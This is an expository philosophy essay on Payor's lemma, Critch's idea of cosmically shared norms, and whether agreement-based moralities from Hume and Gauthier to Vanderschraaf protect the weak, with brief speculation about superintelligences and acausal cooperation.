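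The result grew out of research on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied computer programs that play this game once and can read each other's code. They used provability logic to build programs that can cooperate with each other even if their code differs, and that never cooperate with a program that betrays them.

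A simple program of this kind cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of it cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, according to which a system that can prove "if x is provable, then x is true" can also prove x. Here, x is "both programs cooperate". If x were provable, each program could prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, so by the theorem they can also prove x.

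James Payor found a shorter proof, which Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). By Critch's count, it takes about 6 lines of logic, versus about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. Critch then explained it in everyday language in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023).

Let x now mean "everyone in the group supports the norm". The symbol □x means that the group can prove x, the arrow means "if … then", and ⊢ marks a statement as proved. Payor's lemma is:

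If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The part in brackets, □x → x, means that if the group proves everyone will support the norm, everyone will. Critch calls a group like this trustworthy. A group can fail this condition, because software that checks proofs can have bugs and groups of people can misjudge themselves. The lemma assumes that the group will support the norm if it can prove that it is trustworthy. It follows that the group will support the norm.

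The proof needs two rules. Necessitation means that once something has been proved, the group can prove that it is provable. Distributivity means that if the group can prove both "if x, then y" and x, it can also prove y.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If everyone supports the norm, the group is trustworthy. | If x is true, "if anything, then x" is true as well. |
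| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | If the group can prove that everyone supports the norm, it can prove that it is trustworthy. | Line 1 and the two rules |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | If the group can prove that it is trustworthy, everyone supports the norm. | The assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | The group is trustworthy. | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | The group can prove that it is trustworthy. | Line 4 and necessitation |
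| 6 | x | Everyone supports the norm. | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof uses only these two rules, so it works even in the weakest standard logic of this type, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out.

Critch's theorem applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system. Each cooperates if it can prove that a convincing argument for "everyone cooperates" would be enough to make everyone cooperate. It follows that all three cooperate. A reader commenting on *Comparing Payor and Löb* likened this to an assurance contract, where each donor promises to pay only if enough others promise too. People sign such a contract more readily than they give unconditionally, and if they all sign, the project gets its funding.

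Critch's claim in *Acausal normalcy* that moral reflection can finish rests on this result. Someone can ask whether people asking this same question would support a norm, and support it if the answer is yes. This circular-sounding reasoning has the same form as the lemma, which takes only six lines to prove.

### What the lemma assumes

The argument depends mostly on line 3, which requires the group to consist of agents who will support the norm once they can prove that the group is trustworthy. The lemma gives no reason to expect any particular group to meet this condition.

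A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* found this disposition strange. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so the agents would also cooperate if they could prove that there was no convincing argument for general cooperation. The commenter called this self-destructive and asked why any agent would make itself that way.

Payor replied that the case never arises, because by Löb's theorem the agents cannot prove that no proof of any length exists. He suspected that the construction worked because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out", and thought the idea deserved better mathematics, but he defended the idea as ordinary. When Alice sees that Bob's choice depends on what he expects from her, she can choose what to do, knowing that her choice determines what Bob will find when he thinks about her. She doesn't have to trace his thoughts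 about her thoughts forever.

That works if Bob can predict what Alice will do. In Payor's example they have perfect models of each other, perhaps because each can read the other's source code. Two civilizations that have never met could only guess. The model also allows proofs of any size, which *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* concedes is unrealistic for agents with limited time. In one sketch of a more realistic version, the agents look for progressively longer proofs. Its proposer claims that two such agents cooperate if both have enough time to search, and betray each other otherwise.

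*Comparing Payor and Löb* notes that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because it can depend on whether one agent reasons from slightly stronger axioms than the other. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* proves a version for them, though its author had not yet confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* was unconvinced by the whole approach, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond toy versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

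Even if all these problems were solved, x could still be anything. The same six lines work if x is "everyone shuns the weak neighbour" instead of "everyone supports the norm". The reader who compared the lemma to an assurance contract made the related point that it is harmful fatalism to bring about a bad outcome because one believes it is coming. Agents need some other way to judge whether x is worth supporting.

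They also need to know who "everyone" is. Three landowners with drills might prove to one another that they will all respect a rule about wells. Their proof would be sound even if the rule left their neighbours without water, because the neighbours were never in the group.

### Who counts as everyone

Critch's proposal for choosing the population less arbitrarily is itself recursive. It starts with a distribution of minds D and repeatedly averages whom each mind would count, producing D′, D″ and so on. An objection in the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* was that this might end in agents who count only themselves.

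The commenter reasoned that weight passes along chains. If X counts Y, and Y counts Z, averaging gives Z some of X's weight, even if Z counts neither of them. The commenter thought this outcome more likely because some minds may see risks in thinking hard about who else exists, and so settle on a crude answer early.

The drift can be strong. Suppose sociable minds start with 99 per cent of the weight and solitary minds with 1 per cent. In each round, the sociable minds give 90 per cent of their weight to sociable minds and 10 per cent to solitary ones, while each solitary mind keeps all its own. The solitary minds hold about 11 per cent of the weight after one round, about 65 per cent after ten, and about 88 per cent after twenty.

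Critch replies that civilizations do better when their members take account of one another. This is a reason for sociable minds to give solitary ones little weight. If sociable minds gave solitary ones one thousandth of their weight, they would take nearly 700 rounds to lose half their share. Such a small weight would make the drift very slow, but only a weight of exactly zero would stop it. Critch could also stop after a few rounds, before the drift had gone far, but the result would then depend more on the D he started with.

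An agent can gain from this kind of averaging without believing that it is alone. Suppose the weak neighbour counts both households equally, while the strong neighbour counts only his own. If each starts with half the weight, the strong neighbour has three-quarters after one round and seven-eighths after two.

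## The objection from unequal power

An agreement about morality can leave the weaker of the two neighbours short of water in three ways. The people who agree may not count her as one of them (a failure of membership). They may count her but settle on a rule that lets her neighbour drill (a failure of content). Or they may settle on a rule against drilling that he then ignores (a failure of adherence). A reply to the objection may fix one of these failures without fixing the others.

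### Membership: who can be wronged

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* counts taking something as stealing only if it is taken from an agent or subsystem "capable of mutual coordination". Under this definition, nothing can be stolen from a being that can't coordinate with others. The phrase doesn't specify how much coordination is enough, or with whom. For example, hens coordinate with each other but hardly with the farmer who takes their eggs, so it is unclear whether the farmer is stealing.

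Some of Critch's other verdicts also favour possible partners. He thinks the cosmic Schelling answer is that it is bad to permanently exclude a class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, from coordination. He also thinks it is good to choose partners carefully, because this rewards those who can show that they are trustworthy. These verdicts would help someone whom others had wrongly turned away, but not a being that could never take part in coordination.

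Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments, prompted by his habit of shutting down his coding agents. He argued that the norm against stealing depends on two features of human life today. First, people can't give one another the same values, so they have reasons to steal. Second, thieves can't create loyal helpers, so they can't make full use of what they take.

Another commenter replied that killing a coding agent isn't good just because the owner loses little by it. The trained model survives, and only the agent's notes and recent reasoning disappear. If every agent needed years of practice, as a human programmer does, its owner would give a failing agent a different task. That is probably true, but then the difficulty of replacing an agent is what protects it, and a worker whom an employer can replace by tomorrow morning has little protection.

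A third commenter thought that reclaiming the agents' resources was not stealing in Critch's sense, because the agents currently have no resource boundaries or rights. The commenter admitted that the question would be harder in worlds only slightly different from ours. Excusing the owner this way is risky for the weak, because it implies that taking the weaker neighbour's water crosses no boundary if nobody recognizes her claim to it.

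The same commenter, considering today's language models, grass, redwoods, ants, chickens and dogs, doubted that the universe has norms that stop very powerful things from destroying very weak ones. The commenter found it obvious that norms of coordination make sense between parties whose power differs by at most a few factors of ten, though perhaps only if they can communicate or adapt to each other. Respecting the boundaries of somewhat weaker beings also seemed fairly reasonable, but the commenter wanted a stronger argument before applying this to grass.

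Critch asked whether the commenter meant that grass should get no protection or only less than humans. Critch agreed that it should get less, but warned that treating a small value as zero can have large moral consequences at larger scales. Someone else objected that if grass has any value, enough of it must outweigh a human. Critch answered that each additional bit of grass might be worth less than the one before. The objector replied that philosophers had already tried this idea against the Repugnant Conclusion, and that it doesn't work. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very good ones.

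Whoever is right about that, Critch's suggestion has a drawback for the weak. If all the grass there could ever be counted for no more than one person, no amount of grass could outweigh two people. But destroying half of an enormous meadow would then count as almost no harm, because the remaining half would be worth nearly as much as the whole. The same would be true of hens if we valued them in this way.

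The exchange had also moved away from coordination, because grass can't guess anyone's verdict or turn down a deal. Critch may well be right that grass has some value, and other civilizations might agree, but he gave no argument that they would need to believe this to survive and grow.

People could be in the position of the grass. One commenter thought it plainly acceptable to kill and take from coding agents, oysters and mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), and asked what would stop a large coalition of civilizations from seeing us the same way. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* imagined that the partners would be everyone who honestly tries to work out the shared norms and follow them. That would exclude cheats, but also anyone unable to reason about norms. A review of *Acausal normalcy* suggested that humans may not be advanced enough to count, or that our treatment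 of animals may already have marked us as defectors, whom others are free to treat badly in return.

### Content: a norm that allows the harm

Critch left stable predation and parasitism out of his definition of stealing partly because he wanted a norm that a very wide range of beings could accept. Suppose raiders take a third of a village's grain every autumn. The first raid ruins the villagers' plans, but by the tenth year they expect the raid and sow extra. The raiders may then no longer be stealing in Critch's sense, even though they take as much as before.

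Critch could answer with another of his verdicts, that it is Schelling-good to avoid coercive boundary violations and to prefer bargaining and consent to seizing things. But consent is easy to get from people who are frightened enough, and the villagers might agree to hand over the grain if the raiders offered to leave their houses standing.

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch also gives more influence to large civilizations, which can count against the weak. He considers an act that benefits A at B's expense. He says A's benefit carries little weight if a norm encouraging the act would leave A and B worse off overall, because very large civilizations have a disproportionate effect on the answer.

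Suppose A and B belong to one civilization, and we measure only what helps it survive and grow. If A gains 3 by taking something worth 10 to B, the civilization loses 7, and Critch's argument protects B. If A gains 10 by taking something worth 3 to B, the civilization gains 7, and the argument seems to favour A. Someone who contributes little is more likely to be in B's position in the second case. She may suffer terribly, but her suffering counts only if it slows the civilization's growth.

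A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* expected aggressive, expanding civilizations to end up with most of the resources, because the others would drop out or lose the competition. Critch answers this kind of worry by arguing that cooperation helps civilizations grow. That is plausible among rivals who can damage each other, but a civilization spreading into places whose inhabitants can't fight back has much less need to cooperate with them.

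Wei Dai asked why civilizations would develop norms at all, when each could instead write down its ultimate values as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that they would still need norms about whether, how and how much to merge. They would also have to check that no coalition of civilizations could overthrow the merged values. But this check would only detect objections from those strong enough to overthrow them.

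### Adherence: a norm that the strong ignore

Critch accepts that civilizations can recognize a norm without following it, but he suggests in *Acausal normalcy* that others could support the norm by refusing certain kinds of trade. Refusing to trade works only if the other side wants what you offer, and the weaker neighbour has nothing that the stronger one needs.

The review of the essay made a similar point about motives. The usual argument for being nice to others is that they will then be nice to you. Agents who have less to fear from others will find this less persuasive, even if they agree about what the norm is. Critch also hopes that the strong will spare the weak because they may one day meet someone stronger, but that too depends on how likely they think that is.

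### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume described the extreme case in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would hold their possessions only by our permission.

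This follows from Hume's view of property as a convention. Rules about property are useful among rough equals, who would otherwise fight over things. The strong would gain nothing from keeping such rules with creatures who could never resist them. Hume thought these creatures still had some moral protection, but that it depended on our compassion.

Hume thought animals were too weak for humans to owe them justice. He added that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America had tempted them to think the same of those peoples, and to abandon the restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many nations, he wrote, men had reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women usually managed to win a share of society's rights. His examples show the danger of letting the strong judge who is too weak to be owed justice, since the strong gain by wrongly excluding others.

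### Gauthier's bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even people who care only about themselves have reason to be moral. In his theory, morality is roughly the set of constraints that rational people would agree to if they bargained knowing who they are and what they have.

He had to explain why a selfish person would keep such an agreement when she could gain by breaking it. He argued that people do better as constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by cheating them, and refuse to cooperate with known cheats. Straightforward maximizers cheat whenever they could gain by it, so people who recognize them exclude them from beneficial arrangements.

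This depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose two people get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than cheats only if they recognize each other and cooperate more than three times as often as cheats fool them. Gauthier thought people were "translucent" enough for this, meaning that others can usually, though not always, tell what kind of person they are dealing with.

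The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this makes a person's protection depend on her ability to detect lies. She might be safe from a clumsy con man but not from a skilled one, who can rob her while getting all the benefits of seeming honest.

Gauthier did limit what people could bring to the bargain. Under his Lockean proviso, nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's. He judged better and worse by what each person could have expected in the other's absence. A slaveholder therefore can't beat people into working for him and then demand something in return for stopping.

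The proviso can give odd results, as Carlsmith shows with two men on an island, Big and Little. The island grows fruit worth 10, and Big takes it all. He then beats Little until Little grows him a garden worth another 5. If the fruit would also have been worth 10 without Little, Big has bettered his position by hurting Little, which the proviso forbids. But if the fruit would have been worth 20 without Little, Big is still worse off with 15. It's then unclear whether the beatings break the proviso, because Gauthier lets people worsen someone else's position to avoid worsening their own.

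The neighbour with the drill could use the same excuse. If the weaker neighbour had never existed, he would have had all 100 buckets from the well. Drilling gives him 50, so he can say he is only limiting how much water he loses because of her presence.

Carlsmith's main objection is that the proviso applies only between people who intend to cooperate. In his example, Big and Little can each make one happy day for themselves or give the other person two. If both give, each has two happy days. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, Gauthier's theory gives him no reason not to. The less Little can offer, the less Big needs to gain from burning him to prefer it to cooperating.

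Gauthier accepted much of this. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He also thought people avoided the question of disabled people whose care costs more than they could ever produce.

Carlsmith also thinks Gauthier gives the wrong reason for sparing people. Suppose a selfish man beats up someone sleeping in an alley for fun. On Gauthier's theory, the attacker's mistake is breaking terms he would have benefited from accepting. His victim's pain matters only because it explains why the victim would have bargained for a rule against such attacks. Carlsmith used to find this objection decisive but has softened, partly because the victim's pain alone won't move a selfish man, and Gauthier at least tries to give him a reason that might. Gauthier also expected people who benefit from working together to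 come to care about one another. But this doesn't help Little, because Big never starts working with him.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

An obvious reply is that Big would never have agreed to this if he might have been Little. The economist John Harsanyi developed this idea in two papers, in 1953 and 1955. He proposed that people make moral judgements about a society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members, and argued that a rational person in that position would want the average person to be as well off as possible.

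John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or beliefs about the good life. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties, and then allow only inequalities that helped the worst-off. Harsanyi, by contrast, thought they would risk being badly off themselves in return for a higher average level of welfare.

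To apply this to the well, suppose a bucket that a household needs is worth 1 and a bucket for the lawn is worth 0.1. He needs 30 buckets and she needs 60.

| | Value to him | Value to her | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He drills (50 for him, 10 for her)** | 32 | 10 | 21 |
| **Even split (50 each)** | 32 | 50 | 41 |
| **Split by need (40 for him, 60 for her)** | 31 | 60 | 45.5 |

Someone with an equal chance of being either neighbour would choose the split by need if they wanted the best average. Someone who feared ending up in a household without enough water would choose it too, because it is the only one of the three splits that meets both households' needs.

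This is far better for her than anything she could get by bargaining. But the chooser treats both neighbours alike only because Harsanyi and Rawls set up the choice that way. The actual neighbour knows that he owns the drill. Carlsmith also asks why the neighbour should keep an agreement he never made. People would have agreed to many things in imaginary situations. If a millionaire had offered you enough money, you might have promised to pull out some of your hair whenever you heard a certain word, but nobody made the offer, so you have no reason to do it now.

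Critch's guessing game has something like a veil of its own. The strong neighbour wins by matching the most common answer, so he has no reason to bias his answer towards people with drills. But unlike Harsanyi's chooser, he doesn't have to choose as someone who might turn out to be either neighbour. If he thinks most civilizations have flourished by letting people drill, his honest guess will be that drilling is fine.

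The veil also does not specify who might be behind it, just as Payor's lemma does not specify who "everyone" is. Rawls assumed the parties could cooperate in society over a complete life, and put off the question of people with severe disabilities. He thought we owe animals compassion and humanity, but probably not strict justice. Hume said something similar about his powerless creatures.

### A hundred men without a veil

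Scott Alexander asked in *Cooperation Un-Veiled* what people would agree to if they knew their own strength. He imagined a hundred men, from Mr. 1, the weakest, to Mr. 100, the strongest. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can always oppress the weaker at no risk to himself. A god enforces any agreement they sign but does not otherwise intervene.

Suppose that in each act of oppression, the oppressor gains 1 and the victim loses 1. In a hundred meetings, Mr. 25 can expect to gain 25 and lose 75, so he wants to ban oppression. Mr. 99 can expect to gain 99 and lose 1, so he doesn't. But if the victim lost 100 each time, as when a man in a bad mood breaks someone's ribs to feel slightly better, Mr. 99 would gain 99 and lose 100, so it seems that even he would agree to ban such acts.

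This suggests that men of different ranks would accept different limits, with the strong agreeing to ban only the most wasteful cruelty. Alexander then shows why they wouldn't sign even that ban. Mr. 100 has nobody to fear, so he won't sign. Mr. 99 fears only Mr. 100, so he would give up oppressing others without gaining any protection, and he won't sign either. That leaves Mr. 98 with no protection from the two men above him and no reason to sign. The same reasoning applies to every man down to Mr. 2, who won't promise to leave Mr. 1 alone.

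Alexander called this a stupid result and looked for ways to avoid it. One was to let men form coalitions, since even kings have to worry about being overthrown, but he noted that the strong could also form coalitions to oppress the weak more effectively. The unravelling also depends on every man knowing his exact rank, which real people seldom do. Still, the model shows how much protection for the weak depended on the veil. If every man had an equal chance of being any of the hundred, all would want to ban the rib-breaking, and none would refuse first because he knew he was Mr. 100.

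### What nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's test asks what terms nobody could reasonably reject, and it lets people know who they are when they answer. The strong neighbour may know about his drill, but the drill doesn't make his complaint any more serious.

Scanlon also considered beings who can't understand a principle, let alone reject one. He thought that we owe infants and people with severe mental disabilities the same kind of justification as anyone else. For those who will never understand a principle, we should ask whether they could reasonably reject it if they did. Someone else can act as a kind of trustee and raise the objection for them.

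He was less sure about other animals. He thought people might accept trustees for them too. They might instead say that we have strong reasons to prevent an animal's pain, but that these reasons belong to a part of morality outside what we owe to each other. On both views, an animal's pain matters even if the animal can't bargain.

This does protect people who have no power, because Scanlon's use of "reasonably" assumes that the people looking for principles want to be able to justify themselves to everyone else. Two people who share this aim may well agree on principles, but someone who doesn't share it can understand the principle against drilling and not care. Somebody also has to decide which beings get a trustee. If drilling would dry up a stream, the fish have a complaint only if people have already decided to give them one.

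### Justice for people who can't contribute

Other philosophers have challenged the idea that justice depends on what people can do for one another. In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), Allen Buchanan argued that people have basic rights because of their needs and other personal features, whether or not they can contribute. He saw no reason why the ability to benefit or harm others, which is a strategic advantage, should determine who has rights.

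He later added that how much someone can contribute depends partly on the society around them. In *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996), he compared a society's choice of which skills people need to a family's choice of card game. If the family plays bridge, the small children can't join in. They could join in a simpler game, though the adults might find it dull. By deciding which skills people need to take part, a society helps decide who counts as disabled. If only contributors have a claim to justice, the people left out by that decision can't object that it is unjust.

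That is a difficulty for Gauthier on his own terms. He needs to know who can contribute before he can say who is party to the bargain, but who can contribute depends on the kind of cooperation the parties choose. Buchanan accepted that the adults have a real interest in playing bridge. Anyone who says they should weigh that interest against the children's interest in playing at all is assuming that the children already count.

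In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum criticized the social contract tradition for confusing the people who choose the principles of justice with the people the principles are for. Its theorists imagined the choosers as roughly equal and independent adults and wrote principles mainly for people like that. They left disabled people, foreigners and animals to be dealt with later or not at all. Nussbaum proposed that everyone is entitled to a decent level of certain capabilities, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings. She thought people cooperate out of compassion and a love of justice as well as for gain.

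Her distinction offers Critch a way to deal with membership. His respondents have to be able to reason about one another, but the question they answer can be about anyone. They could ask whether it is good or bad to torment a creature that can't coordinate with anybody and so couldn't take part itself. This doesn't settle what they would answer, since the argument for kindness to such a creature may be longer than the argument against robbing a trading partner.

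Gauthier could object that Buchanan and Nussbaum assume the concern for others that he was trying to justify. He would have a point, since a selfish person can deny that other people's needs give him any reason to act. But Gauthier's argument gives that person no reason to help the weak either.

### Mutual advantage with the vulnerable included

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf tried to justify protecting the vulnerable without assuming impartial concern. The critics had assumed that if justice is a set of rules that people follow for mutual advantage, only those who contribute to the benefits can have a share of them. In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf argued that the theory doesn't need this requirement. He showed that people could have selfish reasons to follow a rule that gives a share to those who contribute nothing.

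Suppose each able person in a village gains 10 a day by working with the others. The villagers have a rule that every able person must use 2 of this to help those who can't look after themselves, and that nobody works with anyone who doesn't. Someone who follows the rule keeps 8 a day, while someone who breaks it keeps all 10 today but gets nothing from the others from tomorrow on. Even a villager who feels no sympathy will do better by helping, as long as she expects the rest to enforce the rule.

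The people who receive help need no power of their own, because the able villagers enforce the rule against one another. Like the convergence argument, this one relies heavily on mutual expectations. If the villagers all expect one another to help the vulnerable, they all have a reason to help. Vanderschraaf suggested that such a society might also protect embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

But the villagers could enforce a different rule just as well. They might refuse to work with anyone who spends effort on the helpless, and then even a kind villager would lose by helping. Or they might have no rule about the helpless at all. Selfish villagers would prefer that, since each would keep 10 a day instead of 8, and the helpless could not punish them for it.

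## The insurance argument: sparing the weak in case someone stronger appears

Vanderschraaf's villagers help the vulnerable because the other villagers would shun them if they didn't. Critch suggests a selfish reason for mercy that doesn't depend on shunning: the strong may not always be strong. He raised it in the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, after a commenter proposed asking the cosmic population whether it is good or bad to exclude beings "with no effective power" from moral consideration and exploit them without limit. The commenter thought the Schelling answer was "good".

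Critch disagreed, unless the phrase also meant that nobody powerful was willing to defend these beings. He speculated that sentient beings in general would like a "cosmic insurance contract" to protect them if they lost their power. They would therefore want a norm against merciless exploitation, say so, and expect most others to do the same. He was less sure of this than of the verdict on stealing, and he wasn't at all confident about how widely civilizations would follow the norm.

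The commenter accepted the exception but thought it covered a great many beings. Nobody powerful has come to Earth to make humans behave better, the commenter argued, so there are probably plenty of creatures elsewhere without a defender. Critch replied that he thinks it reasonably likely that we live in a simulation or a vivarium (a world built as a home for new life), and that those outside would judge how threatening we are by how we treat sentient life here. Even if we don't, our descendants may one day meet aliens who hold our conduct against us.

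The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that any such caretakers would bear more blame for the suffering on Earth than humans do, and that they evidently don't care enough to step in. The commenter also expected the first powerful aliens we meet to be more pragmatic and expansionist than we are. By then the two were arguing about different things. Critch was defending a claim about what civilizations would call good, and he repeated that a norm can be the Schelling answer even if few follow it. The commenter cared about whether anyone would follow it. Critch did not reply to the commenter's last question, which was whether he also rejected the narrower claim about beings with no defenders.

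### What the insurance is worth

Insurance is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let p be the chance that a strong agent will one day meet someone stronger, and let r be how much its own restraint raises the chance that the stronger party will show restraint too. L is what the agent would lose if the stronger party mistreated it, and G is what it could gain now by exploiting the weak. An agent that cares only about itself should spare the weak if:

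**p × r × L > G**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.5, L is 100 and G is 3. If p is 0.1, restraint is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which is more than the 3 the agent gives up by not exploiting the weak. If p is 0.01, restraint is worth only 0.5, and the agent does better by exploiting them. The two options are equally good when p is 0.06.

The neighbour with the drill can make the same calculation. With the earlier values, he loses 1 by splitting the water by need instead of drilling. If someone with a bigger drill later left him with only 10 buckets, he would lose 21. With r at 0.5, he should share the water if he thinks the chance of meeting someone with a bigger drill is more than about one in ten.

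The number r is the hardest of these to justify. It isn't obvious why someone stronger, whom he has never met, should be kinder to him because he was kind to someone weaker. His choice may be evidence of how people like him behave when they are the stronger party. The stronger party may find out what he did. Or they may both depend on a rule that he would weaken by breaking it.

### Restraint as evidence

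In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), the goal of a newly built machine, 9-tsiak, is to maximize a certain variable. 9-tsiak works out that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any older one would have an unbeatable head start. It therefore builds a model of the older machine it most fears and tries to negotiate its surrender with the model, which greets it as "Younger Brother".

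A younger machine could hope for the same treatment from 9-tsiak that 9-tsiak hopes for from an older machine. If 9-tsiak and the oldest machine reason in the same way, 9-tsiak learns something about how the oldest will treat it by deciding how to treat the youngest.

Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Suppose you play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. Your copy will decide whatever you decide, so you can expect to do better if you cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists think you should consider only what your choice causes, and it doesn't cause your copy's choice. For them, r is zero however similar you and your copy are.

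Even for those who accept the reasoning, r shrinks as the agents become less alike. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld applied the idea to a very large universe, arguing that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but have different values. If we give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. The agents we help needn't be the ones who help us, so the idea suits a hierarchy in which agents help only those weaker than themselves.

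But Oesterheld's argument gives us a reason to help only other superrational cooperators. A hen doesn't reason about what agents like her would do, so being kind to her is not a way of cooperating with her. She benefits only if some cooperators care about hens. Many probably do, but then she depends on their sympathy, much as Hume's powerless creatures depended on ours.

Alexander's 2018 essay *The Hour I First Believed* goes further. In its argument, as Heinen (2022) describes it in *Universes Out of Sync*, superintelligences in universes that can never communicate simulate one another, predict how a negotiation between them would go, and each adopt a compromise between all their values. Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to explain why the powerful ones would give the weaker ones a fair share.

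In the puzzle, God tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 had it landed heads. His predictions are never wrong. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the $5. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because such people make nearly half a million dollars on average. Alexander thinks a powerful machine should likewise give weight to the values of weaker ones, because it might have been one of them.

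Unlike ordinary insurance, this doesn't depend on p. The strong machine pays even if it knows it will never meet anyone stronger, because it could have lost the coin toss that it won. The argument is closely related to the veil of ignorance and has the same weakness, which is that a machine that cares only about how things actually turned out will keep its $5.

Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on the essay, raises the problem of whom to count in the trade. Some superintelligences may never have had a chance of being strong, perhaps because their values are too complicated or require them to leave resources unused. There is then no possible outcome in which they are strong enough to return the favour, and it is unclear whether they should count equally. Counting every individual creature instead would reward whichever kind breeds fastest. Issawiki also points out that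 a machine built to consider only what it causes may never start trading in this way, however much it improves itself. Its universe would remain outside the trade, and the others would have no reason to care about it.

Heinen argues that this kind of trade is impossible because a perfect simulation of a universe would be a real universe, and by Alexander's own assumption real universes can't communicate, so the machine couldn't learn anything from its simulation. This isn't convincing, because a machine can study a copy running on its own hardware without receiving any signal from the original. Heinen's stronger objection is that an imperfect simulation would drift away from the universe it was meant to copy, and the machine could never check how far. Critch avoids some of this problem by having civilizations reason about one another in general terms without simulating anyone. But general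 reasoning about strangers also introduces error, and the more error there is, the less an agent can infer from its own restraint about anyone else's.

### Restraint in front of an audience

If stronger parties can see how an agent has behaved, they can reward or punish it, and the agent no longer has to resemble them. Suppose civilizations meet in a chain, each stronger than the one before. Whenever two meet, the stronger can share, which gives each a payoff of 2, or exploit, which gives the stronger 3 and the weaker 0. If all civilizations always exploit, none can do better by sharing, because the next one up will exploit it anyway.

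Under another self-sustaining rule, each civilization treats the weaker one it meets as well as that one treated the civilization below it. A civilization that shares then gets 2 now and 2 later from the next stronger civilization, for a total of 4, while one that exploits gets 3 now and nothing later. If a stronger civilization may never appear, sharing yields more on average only when the chance that one will appear is greater than one half.

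Each civilization also has to know what the last one did. The exploiter has a strong reason to lie, and if it has wiped out its victims, there may be no one left to contradict it. Critch's observers would avoid this problem if they had been watching all along. He thinks humans and AI systems are both less likely to have their simulation shut down if they pay some attention to broadly shared moral principles.

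The observers' standards are harder to guess. Critch expects them to dislike cruelty to sentient life, partly because it suggests that we are dangerous, but an observer who could switch us off has little to fear from us. The aliens his commenter expects might prefer a ruthless ally to a gentle one. In that case r would be negative, and sparing the weak would make things worse for whoever did it. If we know nothing about what the observers want, the possible rewards and penalties for mercy may cancel out, so Critch needs some reason to think that they favor mercy. His theory of shared norms is meant to provide one, but the commenter objected that powerful civilizations might recognize such norms without acting on them.

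### A rule that the strong also need

A much older version of the argument does not depend on similar minds or hidden observers. In 416 BC, Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos, which had refused to join its empire, and demanded that it submit. The historian Thucydides describes the talks, though he probably composed the speeches himself. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice because, they say, it matters only between parties of equal power. The Melians answer that Athens would be unwise to destroy a "common protection", the chance for anyone in danger to appeal to what is fair. They say Athens has more interest than most in preserving this protection, because if Athens ever falls, its enemies will take a terrible revenge.

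The Athenians say they are content to take that risk. They expect a rival power such as Sparta to treat a beaten enemy less harshly than rebellious subjects would, and they worry that sparing Melos would make them look weak to their subjects. They also say that everyone rules wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same in their place. If that is true, Athenian restraint won't make anyone else more restrained, so r is zero. The Melians refused to submit but surrendered after a siege, and the Athenians killed the men of fighting age and sold the women and children into slavery.

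Twelve years later, Athens lost its war with Sparta. According to the historian Xenophon, when news of the decisive defeat reached the city, people stayed awake all night, afraid that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens. The Spartans refused, saying that they would not enslave a city that had done great service to Greece in the wars against Persia. Historians have suspected that the Spartans also wanted a counterweight to Thebes.

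Athens did meet someone stronger, as the Melians had warned, but Sparta spared it, as the Athenians had expected. Athens' treatment of Melos probably gave its enemies one more reason to demand revenge, but it didn't decide Athens' fate. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to assume that r is large just because p is.

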